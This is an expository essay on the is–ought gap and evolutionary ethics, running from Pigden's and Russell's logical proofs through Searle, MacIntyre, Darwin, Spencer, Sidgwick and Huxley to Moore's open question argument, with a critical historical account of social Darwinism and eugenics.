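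The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that "hedgehog" appears only in the conclusion of a valid argument, and that replacing it with "bachelor" would make the argument invalid. Then there is a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion about bachelors is false. Since the premises do not contain "hedgehog", we can interpret the word as meaning "bachelor" without changing whether they are true. The premises are then true and the original conclusion false, which contradicts the assumption that the original argument was valid.

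This deals with both horns of Prior's dilemma. In the first argument, "ought" is vacuous. In the second it is not, but it also appears in a premise. So an argument from facts alone can have moral words in its conclusion, but only vacuously.

Pigden's proof covers only non-logical words. Many logicians treat "ought" as a logical word, like "not" or "necessarily", with rules of its own. One common rule is that whatever ought to be so is also permissible. Another is that "ought" implies "can", which George Mavrodes used against Hume in 1964. If people ought to do only what they can, then "the villagers cannot save the forest" entails "it is not the case that the villagers ought to save the forest". Pigden has to reply that such rules belong to particular moralities and not to logic. Luther provides some evidence for this, since he thought that people have obligations they cannot fulfil, and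 he was not contradicting himself. Still, excluding these rules from logic is a large concession to make in defence of Hume's Law.

### A barrier that is not special to ethics

The philosopher Gillian Russell has found a way to avoid this drawback. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) uses a standard interpretation of "ought", in which some of the ways the world might be count as ideal, and "It ought to be that *A*" is true if *A* holds in every ideal world. Russell calls a sentence normative if it can go from true to false when we change which worlds count as ideal but leave the facts alone. "The forest is standing" keeps its truth value under any such change. "The forest ought to be standing" may become false if we stop counting worlds with a forest as ideal and instead count the ones with a school and a wheat field.

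Let Γ be a set of premises that no change of ideals can make false, and let φ be a normative conclusion. Russell proves that Γ does not entail φ unless φ is true under every choice of ideals whenever Γ is true. If this exception does not apply, then in some situation Γ is true and some choice of ideals makes φ false. Γ is still true under that choice, because no change of ideals can make it false, so the argument from Γ to φ is invalid.

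Prior's first argument falls under the exception, because given that tea-drinking is common in England, the mixed sentence is true whatever the ideals are. One premise of his second argument is not purely factual, because a change of ideals can make it false. Mavrodes's argument also falls under the exception, because if the villagers save the forest in no possible world, they save it in no ideal world. Facts can therefore entail a moral conclusion, but only one that, given those facts, holds whatever the ideals are. Such a conclusion is occasionally useful, since it can give the villagers a reason to stop blaming themselves for what they could not prevent, but it will not help them decide which ideals to have.

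The same proof gives four other barriers:

- Statements about particular cases do not entail a universal one.
- Statements about the past do not entail one about the future.
- Statements about how things are do not entail that they must be so.
- Statements without words such as "I" and "here" do not entail statements that depend on them.

In each case we can change something that leaves the premises true but makes the conclusion false. Two of the Cambridge spies, Burgess and Maclean, fled to Russia. This stays true however many more spies we add to the list, but "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" becomes false when we add Blunt. A man may know that the police will arrest the suspect but be unable to deduce that they will arrest *him*, if he does not know that he is the suspect. Prior's trick works against all of these barriers too. For example, if Moore belonged to a certain Cambridge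 society, then either he belonged to it or the climate will collapse.

Reviewing Russell's book on the subject, Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, argues that the is–ought gap is no reason to think that moral claims cannot be true. Nobody thinks that statements about the future cannot be true merely because statements about the past do not entail them. In his earlier paper, Pigden suggested why so many philosophers had thought otherwise about moral claims. The logical positivists of the mid-twentieth century believed that talk of ordinary objects, such as hedgehogs, reduces to talk of actual and possible sensations. They therefore saw no gap between sensations and objects, which made the gap between facts and values look unique.

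The comparison with the future is useful to those who hope for a science of ethics, because scientists treat past observations as evidence about the future even though those observations don't entail what will happen. Perhaps facts could likewise be evidence for moral claims without entailing them. But an astronomer who predicts an eclipse can wait and see whether it happens, and it is much less clear what would test a moral claim in this way.

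### Searle's promise

A valid deduction from "is" to "ought" needs a premise containing "ought" or a similar word, but that premise could be true by definition rather than a controversial moral principle. "Fritz has no wife" does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logic alone, since the argument has the same form as "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers". But anyone who knows what "bachelor" means can supply the missing premise, as Pigden explains in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011). If moral words had definitions like this, one could deduce an obligation from facts and a definition.

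In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, John Searle (1964) claimed to derive a statement about what someone ought to do from statements of fact, in five steps. He was challenging the view that any step from facts to values commits what he called the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore had coined that name for a different mistake, defining "good" as some other property.

| Step | What is supposed to justify it |
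|---|---|
| 1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." | Observation |
| 2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars. | In normal conditions, saying those words is promising, and conditions were normal: Jones was sober, serious and not acting in a play |
| 3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay. | This is part of what "promise" means |
| 4. Jones is under an obligation to pay. | Whoever takes on an obligation has it, other things being equal, and here they are equal |
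| 5. Jones ought to pay. | One ought to do what one is obliged to do, other things being equal, and here they are equal |

The phrase "other things being equal" seems to bring in a value judgment, because we have to weigh competing considerations to decide whether Jones must still pay if Smith plans to buy a gun with the money. Searle answered that in many cases nobody has a reason against paying, so there is nothing to weigh. If this did not satisfy a critic, he was willing to move the phrase into the conclusion, so that it reads "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." This is fair, and the qualified conclusion is still an "ought".

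The more serious objection concerns the word "promise". Antony Flew, in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), distinguished a reporter from a participant. An anthropologist's report that Jones did what these people call promising implies only what they think he ought to do, not what he ought to do. Someone who says without reservation that Jones promised has already accepted the institution of promising and its rule that people should keep their word. Flew compared "promise" with words such as "infidel". A man can meet the factual conditions for being called an infidel, but no one has to share the condemnation that the word carries.

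Searle anticipated the objection. He replied that one can always construct a parallel argument about what people call promising, but that this does not show his own argument to be invalid. He was right about validity, but Flew's objection concerns the second step, which does seem to need more than observation. Sikora (1975) took a similar line, accepting that a promise entails an obligation but denying that one can establish on purely factual grounds that somebody has promised.

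Duelling makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose that, under a code of honour, "accepting a challenge" means taking on an obligation to fight. Searle's five steps then lead from a gentleman's words to the conclusion that, other things being equal, he ought to fight. Few people now accept this conclusion. Those who reject it could say that the code creates no real obligations, but then it is fair to ask why promising does, and the answer will presumably mention trust, fairness or the good that promising does. That is a perfectly good moral argument, but it does not describe how people use words.

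More recently, Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, argues against the third step. A man who does not know that Othello is fictional may promise to protect Desdemona from him. He has made a promise, but he cannot have an obligation to protect someone who does not exist, so promises do not always create obligations. This is a good counterexample, though Searle could probably answer it by adding the factual premise that the people and things mentioned in the promise exist. Tsohatzidis's other objection is more serious. Searle later held that the existence of sentences and promises depends on collective acceptance, and that all such institutional facts carry rights and obligations. If so, the statement that Jones uttered an English sentence is already partly evaluative, and the derivation never had a purely factual starting point.

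### MacIntyre's watch

Promising is an institution that people set up, whereas MacIntyre looked for a bridge in human nature. *After Virtue* (1981) starts with Prior's example that if a man is a sea-captain, he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. This fails Pigden's test, since it follows equally that he *refuses* to do whatever a sea-captain refuses to do. But MacIntyre has better examples. If a watch keeps very poor time and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it is a bad watch. If a farmer gets better yields than anyone in the district and takes the best care of the soil, he is a good farmer. MacIntyre says these factual premises can support evaluative conclusions because "watch" and "farmer" are functional concepts. We understand what a watch is by understanding what it is for, so we cannot fully explain the word without explaining what makes a watch good.

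MacIntyre thinks that in Aristotle's tradition "human being" was a functional concept too. Aristotelian ethics had three parts: human nature as it happens to be, human nature as it would be if people achieved their purpose, and the moral rules that take them from one to the other. In the early modern period, theologians, scientists and philosophers gave up the idea of a human purpose. That left only the moral rules and a view of the untutored human nature they were designed to correct. According to MacIntyre, this is why the Enlightenment attempt to derive morality from human nature had to fail, and why Hume's gap came to look like a timeless truth of logic when it reflected the loss of the functional concept of a human being.

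As history, this fits Hume and Bentham better than Hutcheson. Hume and Bentham do not rely on the idea that humans have a purpose, but Hutcheson may, since he thought that God had designed our moral sense to make us love what does the most good.

Like Searle's argument, the watch argument survives Pigden's result because it relies on a definition that includes a standard. Its weakness is that this standard applies only to watches. A thumbscrew may be an excellent thumbscrew, but it does not follow that anybody ought to use it. To reach a moral conclusion about people, MacIntyre needs a human purpose that gives each of us a reason to pursue it. We know what watches are for because people made them to tell the time, but it is much harder to say what people are for, and a person who rejects a proposed purpose need not be misusing the words "human being".

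In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre tried to do without what he called Aristotle's metaphysical biology. He looked for purposes in shared practices such as farming and chess, and in the shape of a whole human life. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he says he was wrong to suppose that an ethics independent of biology was possible. People are animals who depend on others when young, ill or old, and he argues that they cannot flourish without virtues suited to this dependence. This brings his ethics closer to facts that biologists can study, but it is not purely biological, because he still has to defend his account of human flourishing.

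### Poincaré and Weber on the limits of science

Two well-known statements of what science cannot do in ethics rely on something like Hume's gap. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave one in a 1910 essay on ethics and science, reprinted after his death in *Last Thoughts* (1913). He observed that scientists state their results in the indicative mood ("this is so"), while moral rules are in the imperative ("do this"). Because an argument with two indicative premises has an indicative conclusion, he argued, no combination of scientific results can yield a moral rule.

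Poincaré's argument is a little too simple. "Jones ought to pay Smith" is in the indicative, just like "Jones owes Smith five dollars", so the argument applies to such sentences only if they are really commands. That is the non-cognitivist view, which many moral philosophers reject. Pigden's and Russell's proofs support Poincaré's conclusion better because they do not depend on that view.

Poincaré did think that science influences morals, because scientific work encourages a love of truth and a habit of working for something larger than oneself. He also accepted that a science could study moral feelings, but said that it could no more replace morality than a treatise on digestion could replace a good dinner. In *The Value of Science* (1905) he had separated ethics and science more sharply, claiming that they can never conflict because they never meet. This is an exaggeration, since the Nigerian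 study of children's diets gave the villagers a reason to reconsider whether they ought to clear their forest.

In a 1904 essay on objectivity in the social sciences, and again in his 1917 Munich lecture "Science as a Vocation", the German sociologist Max Weber asked what a scientist can offer someone who has to make a practical decision. The scientist can say whether an end is achievable, which means would achieve it, and what side effects would follow, so that people know what else they value they would have to give up. The scientist can also show which ultimate values a decision commits them to, and whether those values are consistent, but cannot choose the end. Weber's example was medicine. Doctors practise on the assumption that they should preserve life, but medical science does not establish whether, or when, a life is worth living.

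This remains a good description of what economists and ecologists can do for a village with a forest. Russell's exception even supports Weber's point about impossible ends. But Weber also believed that ultimate values conflict irreconcilably and that each person simply has to decide which to serve. This does not follow from the gap between is and ought. Forecasts do not follow logically from past observations either, yet people do not treat the choice between forecasts as a matter of individual conscience. People may be able to give good reasons for ultimate values, although those reasons are not experimental results.

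### Moral facts that are also natural facts

Because of Hume's gap, an argument from how humans evolved to how they ought to live is invalid without a further premise. A biologist can make it valid by adding the premise that people ought to do what they evolved to do, but must then defend that premise, which facts about evolution alone do not entail.

All of this is compatible with ethical naturalism. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, and "there is H₂O in the glass" does not follow by logic alone from "there is water in the glass", yet chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Pigden points out that a moral property might be identical with a natural one in the same way. Perhaps being wrong is the same thing as causing needless suffering, though the words differ in meaning. The statement that they are the same would contain a moral word, so a naturalist could use it as a premise without breaking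 any rule of logic. Moore's open question argument, if it works, shows that the words have different meanings, which this kind of naturalist already accepts. Others would supply the missing premise by definition, as Wilson did when he treated "ought" as shorthand for a certain kind of factual statement.

A naturalist who claims such an identity still needs evidence for it. Chemists could split water into hydrogen and oxygen, weigh them, and recombine them. An equivalent test for wrongness is not obvious, but in the decades after *The Descent of Man* several writers were confident that the study of evolution would provide one.

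## Darwin, Spencer and the first evolutionary ethics, 1871 to 1893

Darwin was more cautious than most early writers on evolutionary ethics. In *The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), he called the moral sense by far the most important difference between humans and other animals, and he quoted Kant's question about where duty comes from. Many able writers had tried to answer it, but Darwin knew of none who had approached it "exclusively from the side of natural history". He proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's.

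### From instinct to conscience

Darwin argued for this in four steps:

1. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, to feel some sympathy for them and to help them. These feelings extend only to members of its own group.
2. Once the animal's mind has developed enough, it constantly remembers what it has done. If it gave in to a strong but brief desire at the expense of a social instinct that is always present, it later feels dissatisfied.
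3. Once the animals can talk, they can tell one another how each ought to act for the good of the group. This opinion influences them because sympathy makes them care about praise and blame.
4. Habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the group.

The second step is to explain why a man who followed one natural impulse regrets that he did not follow another. Darwin admitted that hunger, lust and vengeance are often stronger than the social instincts at the moment of action, so he explained the regret by memory. A man always feels some sympathy for his neighbours, but after a meal he can hardly recall what hunger was like. When he remembers stealing food, he compares a faint impression of hunger with a sympathy he still feels, and wonders why he did it. Darwin also gave the example of the swallow, which sometimes deserts its young in autumn because the urge to migrate is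 so persistent. He thought that if a swallow had a mind that could not stop picturing her nestlings dying of cold, she would feel an agony of remorse at the end of her journey.

This explains well why regret comes after the act and why it lasts, but it works less well when the selfish desire lasts too. Someone who has envied his brother for forty years, and is still glad to have cheated him, has little to regret on Darwin's account. Darwin accepted this, and said that if the man also lacks sympathy he is "essentially a bad man". But the theory explains only the absence of remorse, and the word "bad" is Darwin's own judgment. Regret also differs from the belief that one has done wrong, since people can regret missing a party without thinking it was wrong to miss it.

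Critics objected that a neglected instinct could not account for violent remorse, so Darwin gave more weight to the opinion of others in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874). In 1871 he had written that "ought" seems merely to imply awareness of a persistent instinct. He now wrote that it implies awareness of a rule of conduct, "however it may have originated". One of his new cases came from a magistrate in Western Australia. An Aboriginal man whose wife had died of disease believed he had to kill a woman of a distant tribe in return. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life, and for months the man could not rest or eat. He then disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife said he had killed a woman of that tribe. His own tribe's rules can explain his misery, which sympathy cannot. The revised theory explains how people come to feel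 bound by a rule, whether good or bad.

### People reared like hive-bees

Darwin thought that other intelligent social animals might have a conscience unlike ours. Worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill their fertile daughters, which benefits the hive. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would think of interfering. Such creatures would still have a conscience, and a woman who spared her brother would presumably feel guilty.

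The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick remarked in 1872 that a superior bee would want a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied that this was doubtful, since many human societies had resorted to killing infant girls. Sidgwick could still reply that a bee able to reason might criticise her instincts, as human opponents of infanticide have done. Darwin himself thought that reason had helped to widen human sympathy. Another critic, the Irish writer Frances Power Cobbe, predicted that human virtue would end if people generally accepted Darwin's theory. Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue had so weak a basis.

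Darwin was describing what these creatures would believe, and did not claim that it would be right for them to kill their brothers. Some philosophers now use his example to argue that evolution undermines human moral knowledge as well.

### Loyal tribes

Darwin thought that animals acquired social instincts through natural selection, because individuals that enjoyed company escaped more dangers than solitary ones. Human self-sacrifice was harder to explain. Darwin pointed out that the bravest men, who risk their lives for others, die in larger numbers and often leave no children, so selection within a tribe seems to work against such men. He suggested that people learn to help others because they expect help in return, and that love of praise and fear of blame are much stronger motives. He also thought that habits followed for many generations could become hereditary, an idea that biologists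 later abandoned.

Darwin's other explanation was competition between tribes. A tribe with many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would defeat a tribe with few, "and this would be natural selection". Loyalty could then spread even though loyal people do worse than their selfish neighbours. To see how, suppose there are two tribes of 100 people each.

| | Loyal before | Selfish before | Loyal after | Selfish after | Loyal share |
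|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribe A | 80 | 20 | 112 | 30 | falls from 80% to 79% |
| Tribe B | 20 | 80 | 14 | 64 | falls from 20% to 18% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 126 | 94 | rises from 50% to 57% |

Loyal people become a smaller share of each tribe but a larger share of the total population, because the tribe that has most of them grows while the other shrinks. If no new tribes form, the gain will not last, since selfish people will slowly take over even the mostly loyal tribe. Loyalty keeps spreading only if new tribes form often enough and some of them again consist mostly of loyal people. Biologists still disagree about how often these conditions held in human history.

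### What Darwin concluded about conduct

The historian Piers Hale argues in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* (2021) that Darwin wanted to show that natural selection could account for the noblest parts of morality, although many readers had taken the *Origin* to endorse competition. Hale's reading fits most of what Darwin wrote, but Darwin also drew some normative conclusions.

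Darwin suggested that the standard of morality should be the general good rather than the general happiness favoured by utilitarians. He defined the general good as raising as many individuals as possible to be strong and healthy, "with all their faculties perfect", in whatever circumstances they live. His reason was that the social instincts of humans and other animals had developed for this purpose. He was moving from "is" to "ought", but hesitantly. He recommended the definition only "if found practicable" and thought that political ethics might require limiting it.

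Darwin did not follow this standard consistently. He believed that asylums, poor laws and vaccination allowed weak people to survive and have children, and that this must be "highly injurious to the race of man". By his own definition, this harm should count heavily against such help. Yet he wrote that people could not deliberately neglect the weak without damaging "the noblest part of our nature", and that such neglect would bring a certain and great evil for an uncertain benefit. He also said that reason tells people to extend their sympathy to their whole nation, after which only an artificial barrier keeps them from extending it to all races, and he regarded kindness to animals as one of the noblest virtues. On his own account, selection had produced sympathy only for members of the same tribe, so he was judging the products of selection by a moral standard he already held.

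Darwin repeated travellers' tales about the cruelty and licentiousness of "savages", and ranked peoples by how closely they approached the conduct he admired. In the last chapter of *The Descent of Man*, he argued for open competition among men, with no laws or customs to prevent the ablest from having the most children. But he added that habit, reason, education and religion had done more than natural selection to improve moral qualities.

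### Spencer's argument from the evolution of conduct

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer was far more ambitious. He wrote in the preface to *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that since 1842 his ultimate purpose had been to find a scientific basis for the principles of right and wrong. He published the book out of its planned order because he feared he would not live to complete the series. He considered the task urgent because people were losing the belief that moral rules came from God and had nothing to replace it.

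Spencer defined conduct as the adjustment of acts to ends, so that it includes what animals do. A microscopic creature swims at random and survives only by luck. A cod lays a million eggs so that two may live to breed. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself and warns its herd, and it lives much longer. Spencer measured the advance of conduct by multiplying the length of a life by its "breadth", the amount of activity in it, because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing much less.

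Spencer argued that conduct also evolves in the care animals take of their young, and finally in how they treat each other. A hawk can feed its brood only by killing small birds, but the highest kind of conduct would allow every individual to live fully and raise a family without preventing others from doing the same. People would also help one another. He concluded that conduct could reach this stage only in permanently peaceful societies.

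Spencer then examined the word "good". A good knife cuts well, and a bad umbrella lets in the rain, so people call things good when they serve their ends. People likewise praise conduct that preserves a person's own life, that raises children successfully or that helps others to live. Because these are also the directions in which conduct evolves, he concluded that "good" is the name we give to more evolved conduct. He saw that this was not enough. Someone who thinks that life is a misfortune would blame whatever prolongs it, so one must first ask whether evolution has "been a mistake". Spencer's full argument therefore has three premises:

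1. As conduct evolves, it produces longer and fuller lives for the individual, for offspring and for others.
2. Life brings more pleasure than pain.
3. Conduct is good or bad according to whether its total effects are pleasant or painful.

It follows that the more evolved conduct is, the better it is.

Some algebra, which Spencer did not use, shows how much his argument depends on the second premise. Let *Q* be the quantity of life and *h* the average surplus of pleasure over pain per unit, so that the total value is *Q* × *h*. If evolution raises *Q* from 100 to 150 and *h* is 0.2, the value rises from 20 to 30. If *h* is −0.2, the value falls from −20 to −30, and the most evolved conduct is the worst. A zoologist could confirm everything Spencer said about cod and elephants without knowing whether *h* is positive. Even a positive *h* would not be enough, because *h* might fall as *Q* rises.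 If *h* fell from 0.3 to 0.1 while *Q* rose from 100 to 150, the value would drop from 30 to 15, although life would still be worth living.

Spencer's best argument about pleasure relies on selection. He defined pleasure as a feeling a creature tries to keep and pain as one it tries to get rid of. A species that enjoyed what harmed it and disliked what kept it alive would soon die out, so in the species that survive, pleasure must on average accompany acts that sustain life. He knew that people enjoy drink and gambling, but he thought this was a temporary result of rapid change, because people whose ancestors lived by hunting and war had not yet adapted to peaceful industry.

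This argument explains why eating feels better than starving, but not why life should contain more pleasure than pain. Suppose starvation feels like −10 to one animal and a full stomach like −1, while for another animal the figures are 0 and 9. Both have the same reason to eat, and selection would preserve both, but the first animal's life is always unpleasant. Spencer needed direct evidence that most lives are pleasant on the whole. People may well have such evidence, but it does not come from the theory of evolution.

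The third premise is a fundamental moral principle. Spencer thought everyone accepted it, because pessimists condemn life for its pains and optimists defend it for its pleasures. He also asked whether anyone would still condemn assault if wounds were pleasant and made people fitter for work. This shows that pain is a large part of what makes assault wrong, but pleasure and pain may not be all that matters. Many people would object to a man who spread lies about a dead friend, even if everyone enjoyed the gossip. G. E. Moore's 1903 attack on Spencer concentrated on whether Spencer had confused "more evolved" with "better".

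### A code for perfect people

Spencer reasoned that if good conduct is conduct that brings more pleasure than pain, perfectly good conduct must cause no pain to anyone. His examples were a healthy mother feeding her baby and a father playing with his son. He thought most of what people do is at best the "least wrong" choice, because human nature has not yet adapted to social life. He expected that once it had, people would enjoy their work, take pleasure in helping others and rarely need to make sacrifices. He called the code of conduct for that society "absolute ethics", and the attempt to come as close to it as present conditions allow "relative ethics".

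Spencer defended this order of inquiry by comparing it with mechanics, which begins with ideal levers that do not bend and allows for friction afterwards. Engineers can measure friction, but Spencer admitted that in many actual cases nobody can determine which choice is least wrong. He described a merchant who will go bankrupt, and ruin his family and creditors, unless he borrows from a friend whom he may then ruin too. Spencer's ideal society does not help the merchant decide, because nobody there goes bankrupt.

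### Sidgwick: the choice of ends remains

Spencer's book restated ideas from his earlier works, and Sidgwick had examined its central claims three years before it appeared. In *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice* (1876), Sidgwick warned that "evolution" was a fashionable word with several meanings and that people could easily transfer the prestige of one meaning to another, and he examined each meaning in turn.

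In its widest sense, evolution means only that existing species came from earlier ones by small changes. This implies that the moral faculty developed from something that was not moral. Sidgwick denied that this discredited conscience, as many people thought, or that it supported one moral theory over another, as others did. He argued that all the moral principles people have held developed in this way, including those that contradict each other, so a principle's development cannot show whether it is true. Nor is it a reason to distrust morality in particular, because the ability to do higher mathematics developed even later. Anyone who distrusted every faculty that had developed would also have to distrust the reasoning that led to the theory of evolution.

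People also use "evolution" to mean progress, which could be understood as increasing complexity. Sidgwick thought no one would seriously maintain that complexity is good in itself. People value it because they expect it to bring happiness, so happiness is the end, as the utilitarians had always said. But complexity does not reliably bring happiness, because a society becomes more complex when its members specialise, and a worker who performs one small task all day has a narrower life than before.

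The third possibility is that evolution shows survival to be the end, as Darwin's definition of the general good suggested. Sidgwick replied that fertility would then outweigh the finest moral and intellectual qualities, and that all equally numerous species would seem equally good, except for a slight advantage to older ones, which had proved they could last. Darwin's phrase about perfect faculties does not help, because it contradicts the rest of the definition if "perfect" refers to a standard other than survival, and adds nothing if it refers to survival. Sidgwick allowed that survival is necessary for any other good, and that early societies had needed morality mainly to survive.

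Lastly, Sidgwick considered Spencer's claim that evolution reconciles moral instinct with utilitarian calculation, because the instincts evolved to produce happiness. He asked what people should do when the two conflict. An evolutionist can answer that instincts reflect the experience of ages and are more reliable than anyone's calculations, or that conscious reasoning is the latest stage of adaptation and it is better to calculate openly. The theory supports both answers equally well, so it does not settle the matter.

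Sidgwick's argument is strongest as a challenge to choose between ends. Anyone who says that evolution shows how to live must say whether the aim is complexity, survival or happiness, and defend that choice on grounds other than evolution. Sidgwick chose the happiness of all sentient beings and did not claim to have derived that choice from biology. In *Mr. Spencer's ethical system* (1880), he observed that explaining how a morality arose does not necessarily give it authority. He recognised that Spencer wanted to establish the authority of a future, truer morality, not the existing one.

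### Huxley: the thief and the philanthropist

In May 1893 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's leading public defender, attacked evolutionary ethics in an Oxford lecture, "Evolution and Ethics". He thought that moral feelings had probably evolved, as Darwin said, but that immoral feelings had evolved too, so both had equal support in nature. Thieves and murderers, he said, "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He argued that what supporters called the ethics of evolution was usually only an account of how ethics had evolved. He compared this with the sense of beauty, saying that biologists might one day explain how it evolved, but their explanation would not make anything more or less beautiful.

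He also objected to the phrase "survival of the fittest" because it makes the survivors sound like the best, when they are only the best suited to present conditions. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (1893) quoted his example of a new ice age, in which the fittest would be more and more stunted plants, until perhaps only lichens and microscopic organisms remained. Huxley concluded that a society improves morally by resisting the struggle for existence rather than imitating it. In an 1894 introduction to the lecture, he compared society to a garden that survives only because a gardener keeps out the weeds.

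Andrew Seth's *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893) reported that Huxley's lecture had seemed to many people like a retraction by the prophet of evolution. Spencer complained in a letter to the *Athenaeum* that if moral people were not a product of the cosmic process, it was hard to see what had produced them. Huxley had granted in a note that social life is, strictly speaking, part of evolution. He objected to using evolution to justify morality, because kindness and cruelty both evolved, so their origin gives no reason to prefer kindness. The *Spectator* complained that Huxley had not made his ethical assumptions clear. This is fair, since he relied on an intuition that kindness is better and said little about how anyone knows that the intuition is right. But his argument against justifying morality by its origin does not depend on answering that question.

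### The best case for Spencer

Huxley's argument defeats the view that conduct is good because it evolved, but Spencer held a different view. He could reply that theft is less evolved conduct, since a thief lives at other people's expense, and that more evolved conduct is better because it produces more happiness. He argued for this last premise openly and at length. The historian of political thought David Weinstein reads him as a liberal utilitarian. On this reading, Spencer used evolution for the second of Kitcher's four jobs, to provide facts about which kinds of conduct achieve an end that people already accept. He did not try to cross Hume's gap with biology alone.

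This is a respectable project. If nobody can add up the pleasures and pains of every act, as Bentham's method requires, it makes sense to look for general rules that have allowed people to live well together, and the history of societies is relevant evidence. Spencer thought that war prevents conduct from developing fully, and he mocked bishops who preached forgiveness but voted for military attacks.

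Spencer's confidence about the future is much harder to defend. He believed that habits of peaceful cooperation would gradually become hereditary, so that people would eventually do right by inclination. Without such inheritance, human nature will change in this direction only if cooperative people have more children than others, which he did not show. Huxley's example of an ice age raises a similar difficulty, because conditions may change so that simpler creatures do better. Darwin had warned that "progress is no invariable rule".

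### Laissez-faire, eugenics and "social Darwinism"

Spencer's best-known political conclusion was that the state should do little more than prevent people from harming each other and enforce their contracts. He had reached it by 1851, before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Social Statics*, published that year, he opposed public relief for the poor and described the distress of incapable people as part of a harsh but ultimately kind discipline. He coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin later adopted it. In the United States, the sociologist William Graham Sumner used the phrase against social reform, arguing that the only alternative was the survival of the unfittest.

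Huxley called Spencer's view of government "administrative nihilism". Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden* reports that Spencer retaliated by accusing Huxley of "ethical nihilism". Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, became a socialist, and the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin argued in *Mutual Aid* (1902) that evolution favours cooperation without a state. Sidgwick had already noticed such disagreement in 1876, between the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who concluded from the laws of social progress that government must grow, and Spencer, who concluded that it must shrink.

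Darwin's cousin Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin had quoted the essayist W. R. Greg's complaint that the "careless, squalid, unaspiring" Irish had many children while the frugal Scots had few, so that the "inferior" race would prevail. In Darwin's theory, however, the fitter are those who leave more surviving descendants under the existing conditions. Greg called people inferior even though they were fitter by that measure, so his standard of merit did not come from biology. The same is true of the eugenicists, who wanted to prevent certain people from reproducing because they expected them to reproduce successfully.

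Eugenicists also wrongly treated poverty, crime and "feeble-mindedness" as simple hereditary traits. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a 1933 law. Correct genetics would have removed much of the supposed justification for these laws, but they also depended on the moral claim that a state may decide who has children.

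Many people now use "social Darwinism" for both laissez-faire and eugenics. The American historian Richard Hofstadter made the term popular in *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944). Robert Bannister and Geoffrey Hodgson later found that it had been fairly rare in English before then, and that people had applied it to their opponents far more often than to themselves. The term also covers conflicting policies, since Spencer wanted the state to leave people alone and eugenicists wanted it to regulate their families. Many eugenicists were progressives or socialists. Some historians, such as Mike Hawkins, still find the term useful for theories that apply natural selection to society. Others, including Diane Paul, warn against using these objections to clear Darwin, who opposed neglect of the weak but also thought that competition should continue and that "civilised" peoples would replace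 others.

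## Moore's open question and the case for natural moral facts, 1903 to the present

Sidgwick had asked the evolutionists to say which end they were recommending and to defend it. G. E. Moore, who attended Sidgwick's lectures at Cambridge, went further in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that nobody can define "good" as any natural property, whether pleasure, survival or degree of evolution, and that almost every book on ethics contained such an attempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Sidgwick had already used a form of the argument against Bentham and Spencer, but only in passing.

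### The open question

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his book, Moore compared "good" with "yellow". Physicists can say which light waves make people see yellow, but Moore denied that people mean these waves by the word, since they recognised the colour before anyone knew about the waves. He thought that yellow and goodness are both simple, with no parts for a definition to list. All good things may share some other property, just as all yellow things affect light in a certain way. Moore called it the naturalistic fallacy to mistake this other property for goodness itself.

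His main evidence is the open question argument:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "pleasant".
2. Then the question "This is pleasant, but is it good?" means the same as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
3. Nobody who understands the second question can be in doubt about the answer, but people who understand the first question can be.
4. So "good" does not mean the same as "pleasant".

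Moore thought the open question argument would work against any definition of "good". He tried it on a more elaborate one, that a good thing is one we desire to desire. A man whose school made him ashamed of his accent may wish that he wanted to lose it, and then wonder whether this is a good thing to wish, which is a different question from whether he wishes it. Moore invited his readers to repeat the test on other definitions, so his conclusion depends on every future definition failing too.

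Moore's second argument was about disagreement. If one philosopher defines "good" as "pleasant" and another defines it as "desired", neither can refute the other. The second may prove that people desire things other than pleasure, but that is a psychological claim the first never denied. If both are only reporting how most people use the word, Moore said, they give an absurd reason for acting, since nobody ought to do something merely because most people apply a certain word to it.

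Moore did not deny that pleasure is good. An orange can be yellow even though "orange" and "yellow" mean different things, and he held that "pleasure is good" is informative only because "good" and "pleasure" mean different things. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, concluded from this that Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without refuting naturalism. A naturalist cannot define "good" as "pleasant" and also present "pleasure is good" as an important discovery. A naturalist who accepted that the sentence was trivial would be consistent, but could offer little guidance on how to live.

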